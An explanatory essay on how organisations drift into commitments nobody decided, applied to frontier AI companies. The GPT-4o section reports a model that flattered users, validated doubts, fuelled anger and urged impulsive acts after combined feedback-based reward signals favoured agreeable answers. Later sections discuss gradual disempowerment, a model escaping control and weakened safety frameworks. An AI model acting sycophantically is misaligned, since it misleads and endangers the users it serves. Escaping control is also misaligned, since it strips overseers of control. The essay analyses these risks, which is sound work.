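# How major commitments in frontier AI arise from small decisions that nobody made as a whole

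## What it means for a commitment to arise without a decision

Organisations sometimes find that they can no longer easily abandon a course of action that nobody in them chose as a whole. Political scientists, sociologists and management researchers have studied how this happens since the middle of the twentieth century. There are newer cases, some with serious consequences, at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These cases concern the scale of the systems, the terms of their release, and how much they do without prior approval.

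Code-writing at Google is a modest example. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, reported in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, put the share at around 30% for 2025, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) put it at 50% for autumn 2025 and 75% for April 2026. Engineers used to type a prompt and the AI completed it, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, now describes them as supervising teams of autonomous AI systems.

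Percentages like these measure how far a practice has spread. They don't show whether anyone at Google ever considered, as a separate question, whether engineers should mostly supervise and review. Meta seems different, because someone has to set a target, and Semafor also reports that Meta was targeting similar levels by the middle of 2026.

A *commitment* is a course of action that has become hard to abandon, whether or not anyone chose it. A *decision* is "a choice among alternative modes of action", a definition that *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) takes from an earlier writer. *Drift* is a gradual move to a new practice through steps, none of which was a decision about that practice. By these definitions, a firm can become committed to a course of action it never decided on, and a decision it can easily reverse is not a commitment.

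The sociologist Howard Becker described in 1960 one way in which the cost builds up. People make what he called side bets: they tie interests that have nothing to do with an activity to their carrying on with it. Someone takes a job meaning to stay a year, then joins the pension scheme and puts a child in the school down the road. Neither has anything to do with the work, but resigning now means losing both. Becker added that side bets often come simply from taking part in an organisation, so a person can place one without much noticing. (The extreme case, in which switching costs more than any single actor will pay, is lock-in.)

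A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A developer can keep such a model on its own servers or release it with *open weights*, which means publishing its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

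### Patterns that nobody intended

The best-known account of how organisations take a direction nobody chose is *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (1985), by the management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters. They treated strategy as a pattern in what an organisation does, whether or not a plan came first. They called a strategy deliberate when the pattern matches an earlier intention, and emergent when a consistent pattern forms without one or in spite of one. Pure cases are rare, because a perfectly deliberate strategy would need precise intentions that everyone in the organisation shared and no outside event disturbed, and a perfectly emergent one would need consistent behaviour with no intention behind it.

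"Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent" places real strategies on a line between the purely deliberate and the purely emergent, and names eight types: planned, entrepreneurial, ideological, umbrella, process, unconnected, consensus and imposed. The types in the middle matter most for AI companies. Under an umbrella strategy, leaders set broad limits and people further down choose what to do within them. Under a consensus strategy, members adjust to one another until they all do much the same thing, with no central instruction. A chief executive who tells engineers to use AI tools wherever they help has made a real choice, but she hasn't decided that three quarters of the code will come from those tools.

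Five years later, Mintzberg and Waters (1990) argued in *Does Decision Get in the Way?* that a decision is a construct that observers read into behaviour. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) developed the point in *Opening up Decision Making*. They said that researchers usually start from an action, such as the purchase of a computer, assume that a moment of choice must have come before it, and look for that moment, which they generally find. Yet actions can occur without a decision. A knee jerks when a doctor taps it, and the law recognises murders that nobody planned. Organisations also run on standard procedures, partly so that people can act without deciding afresh each time.

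Much of the argument rests on two stories from the car industry. An executive at General Motors said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." Usually, he explained, someone in a committee summed up a developing position and the others nodded or stated their terms. In the other story, which circulated in Europe, a car firm's top managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Someone may have, but Langley and colleagues think it conceivable that no one did. One person could have made a speculative clay model, another could have seen what it implied for the engineering, and thousands of small choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising could then have led to a new car. The European story is hearsay and the reconstruction is a guess, but it shows that a company could end up with a new model without anyone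 having decided to introduce it.

Not everyone agreed that the concept of decision should go. In published comments on the 1990 article, Andrew Pettigrew leaned towards studying change over time, while Richard Butler defended research on decisions. Chia (1994), in *The Concept of Decision*, objected that replacing "decision" with "action" or "change" overlooked what kind of thing decision-making is. The most useful reply here is Hervé Laroche's, in *From Decision to Action in Organizations*. Laroche accepted much of the criticism but pointed out that people in organisations still believe in decisions. They wait for them, cite them, and act differently once they think one exists. A board that believes it has settled a matter stops discussing it, whatever it actually settled. That seems a good reason to keep the concept, while requiring evidence that any particular decision was made.

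### Questions that never reach the agenda

Powerful people can also find it convenient to say that nobody decided. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that students of power watched only open decisions and so missed half of their subject. In their 1963 article they defined nondecision-making as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A grievance then never becomes an issue that calls for a decision. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from deciding not to act and from deciding not to decide, because in both of those cases somebody has faced the question. They borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider to describe how prevailing values and rules favour some issues over others. In nondecision-making, this bias is enough to keep the question from coming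 up.

Bachrach and Baratz use the example of a study of "Springdale", a pseudonym for a small American town. The school administrators had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every question by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept quiet. Bachrach and Baratz grant that this silence was itself a decision, but it did not result from anyone else's decision about the grievances. The town's leaders did not need to act, because the administrators could foresee how they would.

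According to the article, a nondecision cannot be observed directly, but a researcher can find the grievance and the rules and habits that made voicing it pointless. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objected that the concept of a nondecision lumps together covert control, in which someone actively suppresses an issue, and a general bias for which no particular person need be responsible. He also thought that it sent researchers after the minor details of politics without helping them explain anything.

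Debnam's first complaint is right, and it matters for assigning responsibility. If a vice-president strikes an item from the agenda each time a colleague proposes it, then someone did choose, and calling the result drift protects that person. If the item never comes up because everyone assumes that growth is good and delay is failure, nobody has suppressed anything, though some people may still benefit from the silence. The two cases can look the same from outside, so telling them apart takes evidence about who raised the matter and what happened next.

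### Four questions to ask of any commitment

The arguments above suggest a test for any commitment that an organisation now finds costly to leave.

1. Was there an identifiable moment of choice?
2. Did someone with authority choose?
3. Did that person or body consider alternatives?
4. Did they choose the whole course, or only the next step?

A commitment counts as *decided* if, at some moment, someone with authority chose the whole course with alternatives in view. It is *not decided* if nobody with authority ever chose anything about the practice itself, even if people made many choices about other things along the way. A junior employee's private choice does not count, because it could not bind the organisation. Anything in between is *decided in part*. Usually, someone with authority considered the practice but approved only the next step, or approved the practice without an alternative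 to compare it with.

Deliberate suppression needs a separate rule, because otherwise people could avoid responsibility for a commitment by keeping it from being discussed. Someone with authority who knowingly keeps a question off the agenda has chosen to let the practice continue. That is at least partly a decision, and the account of the case should name the person.

Suppose a small clinic's booking software fails for a week, and a receptionist makes a spreadsheet to replace it. When the software comes back, the doctors keep using the spreadsheet because they have come to like it. One doctor adds a column for test results. A few months later, the practice manager has the billing program read from the file because retyping the figures takes an hour a day. After two years, the clinic could not replace the spreadsheet without closing for several days.

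The receptionist's first morning is an identifiable moment, but she was choosing how to get through the week. The day the manager linked the spreadsheet to billing is also identifiable, and the manager had authority. But she compared the link only with an hour of typing, when the relevant alternative was a proper booking system, and she chose only the next step. The clinic's dependence on the spreadsheet was therefore only partly decided.

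Small changes to the story would change the answer. It would be "not decided" if the doctors had set up the billing link on their own without the manager knowing. If the manager had priced two commercial systems and then adopted the spreadsheet for good, the answer would be "decided", even if she chose badly. And if a nurse had twice asked her to discuss the file at a staff meeting and she had twice dropped the item, she could hardly say later that it just happened.

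### What records can settle, and what hindsight does to them

Minutes can mislead about when a decision was made and who made it, though the date and list of names they give make them the natural place to start. Langley and colleagues imagine a company that announces a new factory and has a board minute recording the decision, although the owner had visited the site and made up her mind six months earlier. The minute may also be vague about what was decided. The same line could refer to picking a site or to making a large bet on a growing market, so it may not show whether the company chose only the next step or the whole course.

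Emails and internal messages are better evidence of what the alternatives were, since people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. Court exhibits are often the same documents, made public by a lawsuit, and can include material that a company would never have published. But the lawyers on each side pick them to win a case, so a damning message may appear without the reply that qualified it. Change logs, the dated lists of edits to a piece of software or a published policy, show the day a setting or sentence changed but seldom the reason. Usage data, such as Google's code percentages, cannot show who made a choice, but it can show roughly when a practice became normal, and so which months of email to read.

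Interviews are the source most open to hindsight. In *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making* (2010), Paul Nutt and David Wilson compare a board to a historian, who interprets an outcome as the result of a series of decisions that the people involved seldom saw as discrete choices. Researchers can make this worse. Langley and colleagues cite a 1985 warning that interviewers tend to build their questions around an orderly sequence of stages, and that respondents remember events as more logical than they were. Self-interest can also lead people to describe the same events as a founder's plan if they ended in success, or as something nobody quite decided if they ended in failure.

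Wilz (2021) takes a stronger position in *“Got any ideas?” “Actually not”*. Using a crisis in civil aviation as her example, she argues that an act becomes a decision only when people name it as one, with phrases such as "that's what's been decided", and that no one can determine when it was made. Her account describes well how acts come to be called decisions, but it would be too generous as a standard for judging companies, because an organisation could avoid having decided anything by never calling its acts decisions. The four questions are instead about conduct, including who had authority, what they compared and how far ahead they were choosing.

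Gaps in the record are harder to deal with than distortions. Langley and colleagues open their article with a father and daughter who are furnishing his flat. Nothing in the shop appeals to them until the daughter notices a black stool, and within an hour they have chosen a table, chairs and a rug, all in black, white or grey. The stool prompted these choices, but the shop had sold out of it, so a researcher looking for the moment of choice would find no receipt for the stool.

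A missing record is therefore not enough to answer "no", and how much it counts depends on the organisation. In a ministry that authorises every expense on paper, the absence of any options memo or approval is fair evidence that nobody chose. In a young company whose founders settle things in conversation, it is very weak evidence, and nobody outside the company will be able to answer some of the four questions.

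## Separate choices whose effects combine

Sometimes even a complete record shows that nobody chose the outcome, because that outcome came from many separate choices about smaller things. The economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article of that title in the journal *Kyklos*.

### The railway to Ithaca

Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and took his example from there. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it, a passenger train served Ithaca in the 1950s. It was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to get there in all weather year-round. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of the people whose choices had led to the closure.

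In Kahn's explanation, each traveller decides about one trip, while the railway adds up those small decisions to make a large one about years of service. If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a hundred times x, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for the total, which they may never have had the chance to consider. Kahn wrote that a consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses. As a test, Kahn suggested asking each resident how much they would have pledged every year, perhaps by buying tickets in advance, to keep the service. If that is more than they spent on it, the market has failed to reflect how much they wanted it.

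Suppose that 1,000 people travel to and from the town, and that each of them values the train as a bad-weather backup at $10 a year, on top of any fares they pay. Together, they value the backup at $10,000 a year. To survive, the line needs $5,000 a year more than it takes in fares. It is worth keeping, because each person could pay an extra $5 a year and still be $5 better off.

But the railway earns nothing for being available as a backup in January. On a clear morning, a traveller finds her car quicker than the train and drives, which is a sensible choice for that morning. The railway's accounts show that people don't use the line, so it closes, and the travellers lose something worth $10,000 to save $5,000. None of them had to consider whether the line should exist when deciding whether to buy a ticket.

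A collection box at the station probably wouldn't have saved the line. Each traveller could reason that her $5 was 0.1 per cent of the sum needed, so it would almost certainly make no difference to whether the line survived. She does best by keeping her money and hoping that the others pay.

Regret doesn't prove that the closure was a mistake, though. If the backup were worth only $4 a year to each person, people might still be sorry to lose it, but their combined $4,000 would not cover the shortfall, and the railway would be right to close the line.

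The four questions set out earlier have different answers for the railway and the town. The railway's managers decided to close the line, but nobody with authority over Ithaca chose the town's new dependence on roads and aircraft, which was also a commitment.

### When small choices do not add up badly

The result depends on there being many travellers. If five firms accounted for all the traffic and each valued the backup at $2,000 a year, their managers could agree among themselves to pay for it, and everyone would notice if one of them refused. The result also depends on what the railway can charge for. Suppose it could sell a $6 annual pass and turn away anyone without one when snow closed the roads. The pass would be worth $10 to each traveller, so all 1,000 would buy it, and the railway would collect $6,000. Each traveller would then be choosing whether to pay for the backup she valued.

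Where neither is possible, a body whose decisions bind everyone may still be able to act, for instance a county that taxes each resident $5. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching text, traces the problem to costs and benefits that buyers don't take into account, or to options the market doesn't offer. It adds that only a government can ask people to make the big decision, and that governments often don't.

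Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, found the same pattern in the loss of natural habitats. Between 1950 and 1970, people converted almost half the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts to other uses, in hundreds of small tracts, although no one had planned this. In Florida, separate choices to add another canal, road, retirement village or well reduced the flow of water into the Everglades and made droughts and fires worse. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes, but offered no survey to support this.

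Odum's case also differs from Kahn's. A traveller who drives helps to close a railway line that she would miss, whereas a developer who fills in a marsh keeps the profit and leaves most of the loss to other people. The developer might well make the same choice if asked about the whole coast. Plenty of bodies also had the authority to act, but Odum complained that federal agencies got caught up in their own bureaucracy and left decisions to lower levels by default, and that politicians found it easier to rule on one plot of land than to adopt a plan for a region. He wanted planners and scientists to learn to think about whole systems, but he didn't expect many of them to do it.

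### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Separate choices can combine badly even in a company, which should be better protected than the travellers were because it has someone who can choose for everybody. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

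OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a longer explanation, starting with how the company builds an update. Staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

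The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal that drew on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and thumbs-up data can favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The memory feature increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the combined effect is OpenAI's best explanation rather than a measured result.

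The buttons also reproduce Kahn's problem on a small scale. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging one answer, not choosing an assistant that agrees with everybody about everything, but a company that trains on these ratings combined may move towards building such an assistant.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, said that this one "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and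 OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it, but none of the launch evaluations specifically tracked it.

The company then had to choose whether to launch an update with good evaluation and A/B test results or hold it back because a few testers had misgivings. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Its account uses the words "we decided" and names no individual. Willison (2025), commenting on his blog the same day, thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' misgivings.

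The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knew it had an alternative when it decided to launch the update. But it didn't decide to make ChatGPT sycophantic, because the people who approved the launch didn't know the update would do this. The sycophancy didn't become a commitment either, since OpenAI still had the old model and could put it back in a day.

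Afterwards the company promised to approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected users to notice little. Explicit approval seems the most useful of these changes because someone now has to choose a personality that might otherwise emerge as a by-product of choices about memory and feedback, though that person still needs the right evidence.

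### Why good changes can fail together

For example, suppose a user asks a model for its opinion of a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter him. The main reward signal scores the honest answer two points higher. Three teams each propose a new signal that is useful elsewhere but gives flattery one extra point here. With *k* of the new signals in place, the honest answer leads by 2 − *k* points.

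Each team tests its own signal alone, and the honest answer still wins by one point, so the change passes. With all three signals in place, the honest answer's lead is 2 − 3 = −1, so the flattering answer wins and training pushes the model towards flattery. No team made a mistake in its own test, at least if the test recorded only which answer scored higher.

A team that recorded the margin would have seen the lead fall from two points to one, and anyone who compared the three results could have predicted that the lead would disappear. Pass-or-fail tests discard this information, as does comparing each version only with the one before.

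Sometimes even the margins don't help, because one change alters the effect of another. A memory feature might do little harm in a blunt model, but it could help a model that already tends to flatter users tell each person what they want to hear. Ten proposed changes form 1,013 combinations of two or more, far too many to test. But a company launches only one combination, and it can test that one, as OpenAI did. Such a test is worth running, though it can only catch the problems it measures.

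### Small steps across a whole society

No board or tester reviews the combined effect of everything that firms, governments and individuals do with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions through this combined effect, without the sudden AI takeover that most accounts of catastrophe describe. The argument has six steps.

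1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function at all.
3. As AI replaces the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
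4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, for example, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend.
6. If the systems all drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

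Much of this rests on the idea that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. A government that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to worry that they might refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work and supplied most of the revenue, the same people could still vote, but a government that ignored them would have less to fear. Workers who lost their wages would also lose much of their influence as consumers. AI systems could also come to produce most of what people read and watch, and this material might spread because it exploits human weaknesses.

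This result can come about without anyone wanting it. A manager who replaces a department with software compares salaries with a subscription, and neither figure includes the slow loss of workers' bargaining power across the economy. If she keeps her staff, a competitor may still replace theirs. All of Kahn's conditions are present, and no authority can levy the equivalent of a county's $5-a-head tax on the whole world. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find ways of measuring human influence, and governments to limit its erosion.

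Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that such a catastrophe could happen without a malicious person or a rogue AI. It is much less clear how likely it is or how fast it could happen. The first step of their argument is also vaguer than it looks. They say they don't mean that existing institutions are just, only that these institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree. A reader who thinks governments already serve a wealthy minority may doubt how much protection there is to lose.

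Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He thinks that gradual scenarios, including this one, leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies react to technology. In his view, feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, and people do very little as they watch their influence disappear.

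Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI provoke a response strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before such AI exists. He expects workers threatened by AI to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did. He also expects them to come into conflict with people who side with the technology because their jobs depend on it or because they have become attached to it. He doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

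These are good reasons not to treat a smooth, worldwide slide as the default, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He says he uses history to suggest possibilities, not to predict. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest interrupted them.

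That last concession matters because people may lose the power to resist. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about labour, a strike becomes a weaker threat as AI improves, and a government with automated police has less reason to give way to a crowd. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether enough people will object, and find a body able to act for them, while employers and governments still depend on their cooperation.

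## Judging each step only against the one before

A practice can change a great deal through a series of approved steps if reviewers compare each step only with the one before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people notice a departure from a standard, see no harm come of it, and gradually accept it.

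### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which a contractor, Morton Thiokol, built in segments. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup, each about 0.28 inches thick. Thiokol had designed the joints so that hot gas would never reach the O-rings.

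On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches off a primary O-ring. It became routine for engineers to take the recovered boosters apart, find an anomaly, analyse it and conclude that the risk was acceptable. They then counted the damage as normal for the boosters and judged the next flight against that standard.

Vaughan insists that this was competent engineering. Thiokol cut 0.095 inches out of a ring and found that it still sealed at about three times a booster's working pressure. In 1984 its engineers calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. The standard had changed from no erosion to erosion of up to 0.090 inches.

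| Flight | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | Tests on a cut ring suggested a comfortable margin |
| 10th, February 1984 | 0.040 inches | Thiokol calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 15th, January 1985 | 0.038 inches, and soot that had blown past the primary rings in two joints | Thiokol told NASA that the next flight might do the same and that this was acceptable |
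| 17th, April 1985 | 0.171 inches on a primary ring at the nozzle, which never sealed, and 0.032 inches on its backup | NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar flight by flight |

The joint that failed on Challenger connected two booster segments. Erosion in joints of that kind never exceeded the 0.053 inches recorded in 1981, so a chart of the worst damage there would have shown no upward trend. But the kinds of damage people would accept changed. By 1985 they were flying after a primary O-ring had failed completely, on the grounds that its backup had held.

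Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought the talk of margins was a mistake. The rings were not meant to erode, so any erosion was evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint. A ring that had burned only a third of the way to failure did not prove that the joint was safe.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. This advice went against their own earlier findings, and gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, which weakened their case. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and Challenger took off at 36°F.

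That launch counts as a decision under the four questions set out earlier. NASA's reliance on eroding O-rings only partly counts as one, because the officials who signed off on each flight had authority but were approving only the next flight.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable images. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and engineers came to see it as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a large piece fell from the same part of the tank and hit a booster. Managers declined to class this as an in-flight anomaly, and Columbia launched two flights later.

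The board concluded that the pattern of Challenger had recurred. Vaughan helped write that part of its report, so the conclusion is not an independent test of her theory. But the foam records do not depend on her, and they show the same sequence, in which a rule was broken, flights landed safely and the idea of what was normal changed.

### Ten steps of 15 per cent

Suppose a review board accepts any change that raises a system's risk by no more than 15 per cent over the previous version. If ten successive changes each raise it by exactly 15 per cent, all ten pass, and the risk ends up at 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05 times its starting level. The board never approved an increase of that size as a whole, and probably would have rejected it.

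If the board had measured the same 15 per cent limit against the first version, it would have rejected the second change, which brings the risk to 1.15² ≈ 1.32 times the original. Even a limit of 50 per cent above the original would have stopped the third change, which brings it to 1.52 times. A stricter limit on each step only delays the increase. At 5 per cent a step, the risk quadruples after 29 steps.

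Small steps add up to a large increase in risk only if most of them go in that direction. If every second change made the system safer by a similar proportion, the total risk would hardly change. But the benefits of relaxing a standard, such as an earlier launch or a cheaper product, tend to be immediate and easy to measure, while the added risk is a guess about something that has not happened yet. Risk adds up the same way when someone lets an AI agent skip one more permission prompt each week.

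### A hip implant and its predecessors

American law uses this kind of comparison to regulate medical devices. Under 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer can often sell a new device without a clinical trial if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The earlier device may itself have been cleared this way.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, in 2008. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after joint replacement records showed that about one patient in eight needed a further operation within five years. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the devices the hip relied on and found a family tree of 95, going back more than five decades.

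The number is so large partly because a manufacturer can cite several predecessors at once, so a design can combine features that no single earlier device had. OpenAI had the same problem with separate changes to GPT-4o. The rules also did not require a predecessor to have worked well, so a manufacturer could cite a device that its maker had withdrawn because it failed too often.

One bad hip doesn't show that the whole procedure is bad. Manufacturers don't have to run a trial for every new screw, and many cleared devices are small improvements on products that doctors understand well. An important difference from the O-ring case is that the FDA was applying a rule Congress had passed in 1976, whereas NASA's staff gradually departed from their own. Congress chose the method of comparison, but neither it nor the FDA ever considered how much the ASR XL differed from the first device in the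 chain of comparisons that led to it.

### Marginal risk and competitors' models

AI developers also have to choose a baseline to compare a new model with. *Marginal risk* is the risk the model adds relative to that baseline, as opposed to its total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so developers can seldom quantify total risk, but they may be able to tell whether a model makes an attack easier than before.

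The baseline can be what a human expert could do, the tools available at some past date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) worry about using a competitor's model in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe. An aircraft maker would be unlikely to persuade a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because a rival's planes had killed more people.

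By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they might lower their own safeguards if a rival with a similarly capable model lacked them. Amazon wrote only that it checks whether its models provide help beyond that of "existing tools", a phrase that may or may not include other companies' models.

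OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it within days. The clause let OpenAI relax its requirements only if it rigorously confirmed that a rival had released such a system, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and remained more protective than the rival.

The idea behind this is reasonable. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one chatbot, an expensive filter on another may protect nobody. But to rely on this argument, a company has to make three difficult judgements.

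The company must first establish that its rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it was still working out whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a company may have little more than press releases and benchmark scores, which can exaggerate the model's capabilities.

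The company must also establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. This is difficult because rivals keep some safeguards secret, and others are hard to detect from a model's behaviour. Different methods can also work equally well, and few companies seem to have a rigorous way of measuring even their own safeguards. Overrating a rival's model or underrating its safeguards gives a company grounds to relax its own, and a company in a race has reasons to want such grounds. It can also err towards caution, but then it bears much of the disadvantage itself.

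The hardest judgement is that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. For deliberate misuse, that is true only if a terrorist knows about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable, and the third unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

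The argument is weaker still for accidents. A chatbot that encourages suicidal users does more harm if more people talk to it, whatever other chatbots do. Each additional model also adds to the risk of losing control of one. If each of two independent models has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent, nearly double the chance with a single model.

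The brief describes two ways companies could weaken their standards even if they judged all this perfectly. In a sudden cascade, one developer abandons a safeguard and the rest follow to avoid falling behind. In gradual creep, each company makes changes that add only a little risk, and nobody tracks the total. This is the same problem as the 15 per cent steps, except that different companies take the steps.

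OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit a cascade. Suppose one developer blocks 60 per cent of dangerous requests and everyone else blocks 95 per cent. Companies that made this promise could drop to 61 per cent, but they could not undercut one another. But the least careful developer would set the floor. If it slipped from 60 to 55 and then to 50, the others could follow it down each time and still truthfully say that they were safer than the competition. The clause that Anthropic adopted in 2024 did not include this promise.

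### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and was the first company to adopt such a framework. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. If the company could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a narrow exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

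In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. It now applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It also replaced its promise to consult governments with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

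Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, reversed the starting point. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also written for GovAI, Anthropic began under the old policy with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors lagged behind. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 also removed the commitment to pause and turned protection against model theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

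The new version was stricter in some respects. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, and promised a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost was comparable. It began to publish a Roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. If the case for going ahead with a model rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the Risk Report.

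By the end of May, three revisions had followed (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and gave it a say over the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

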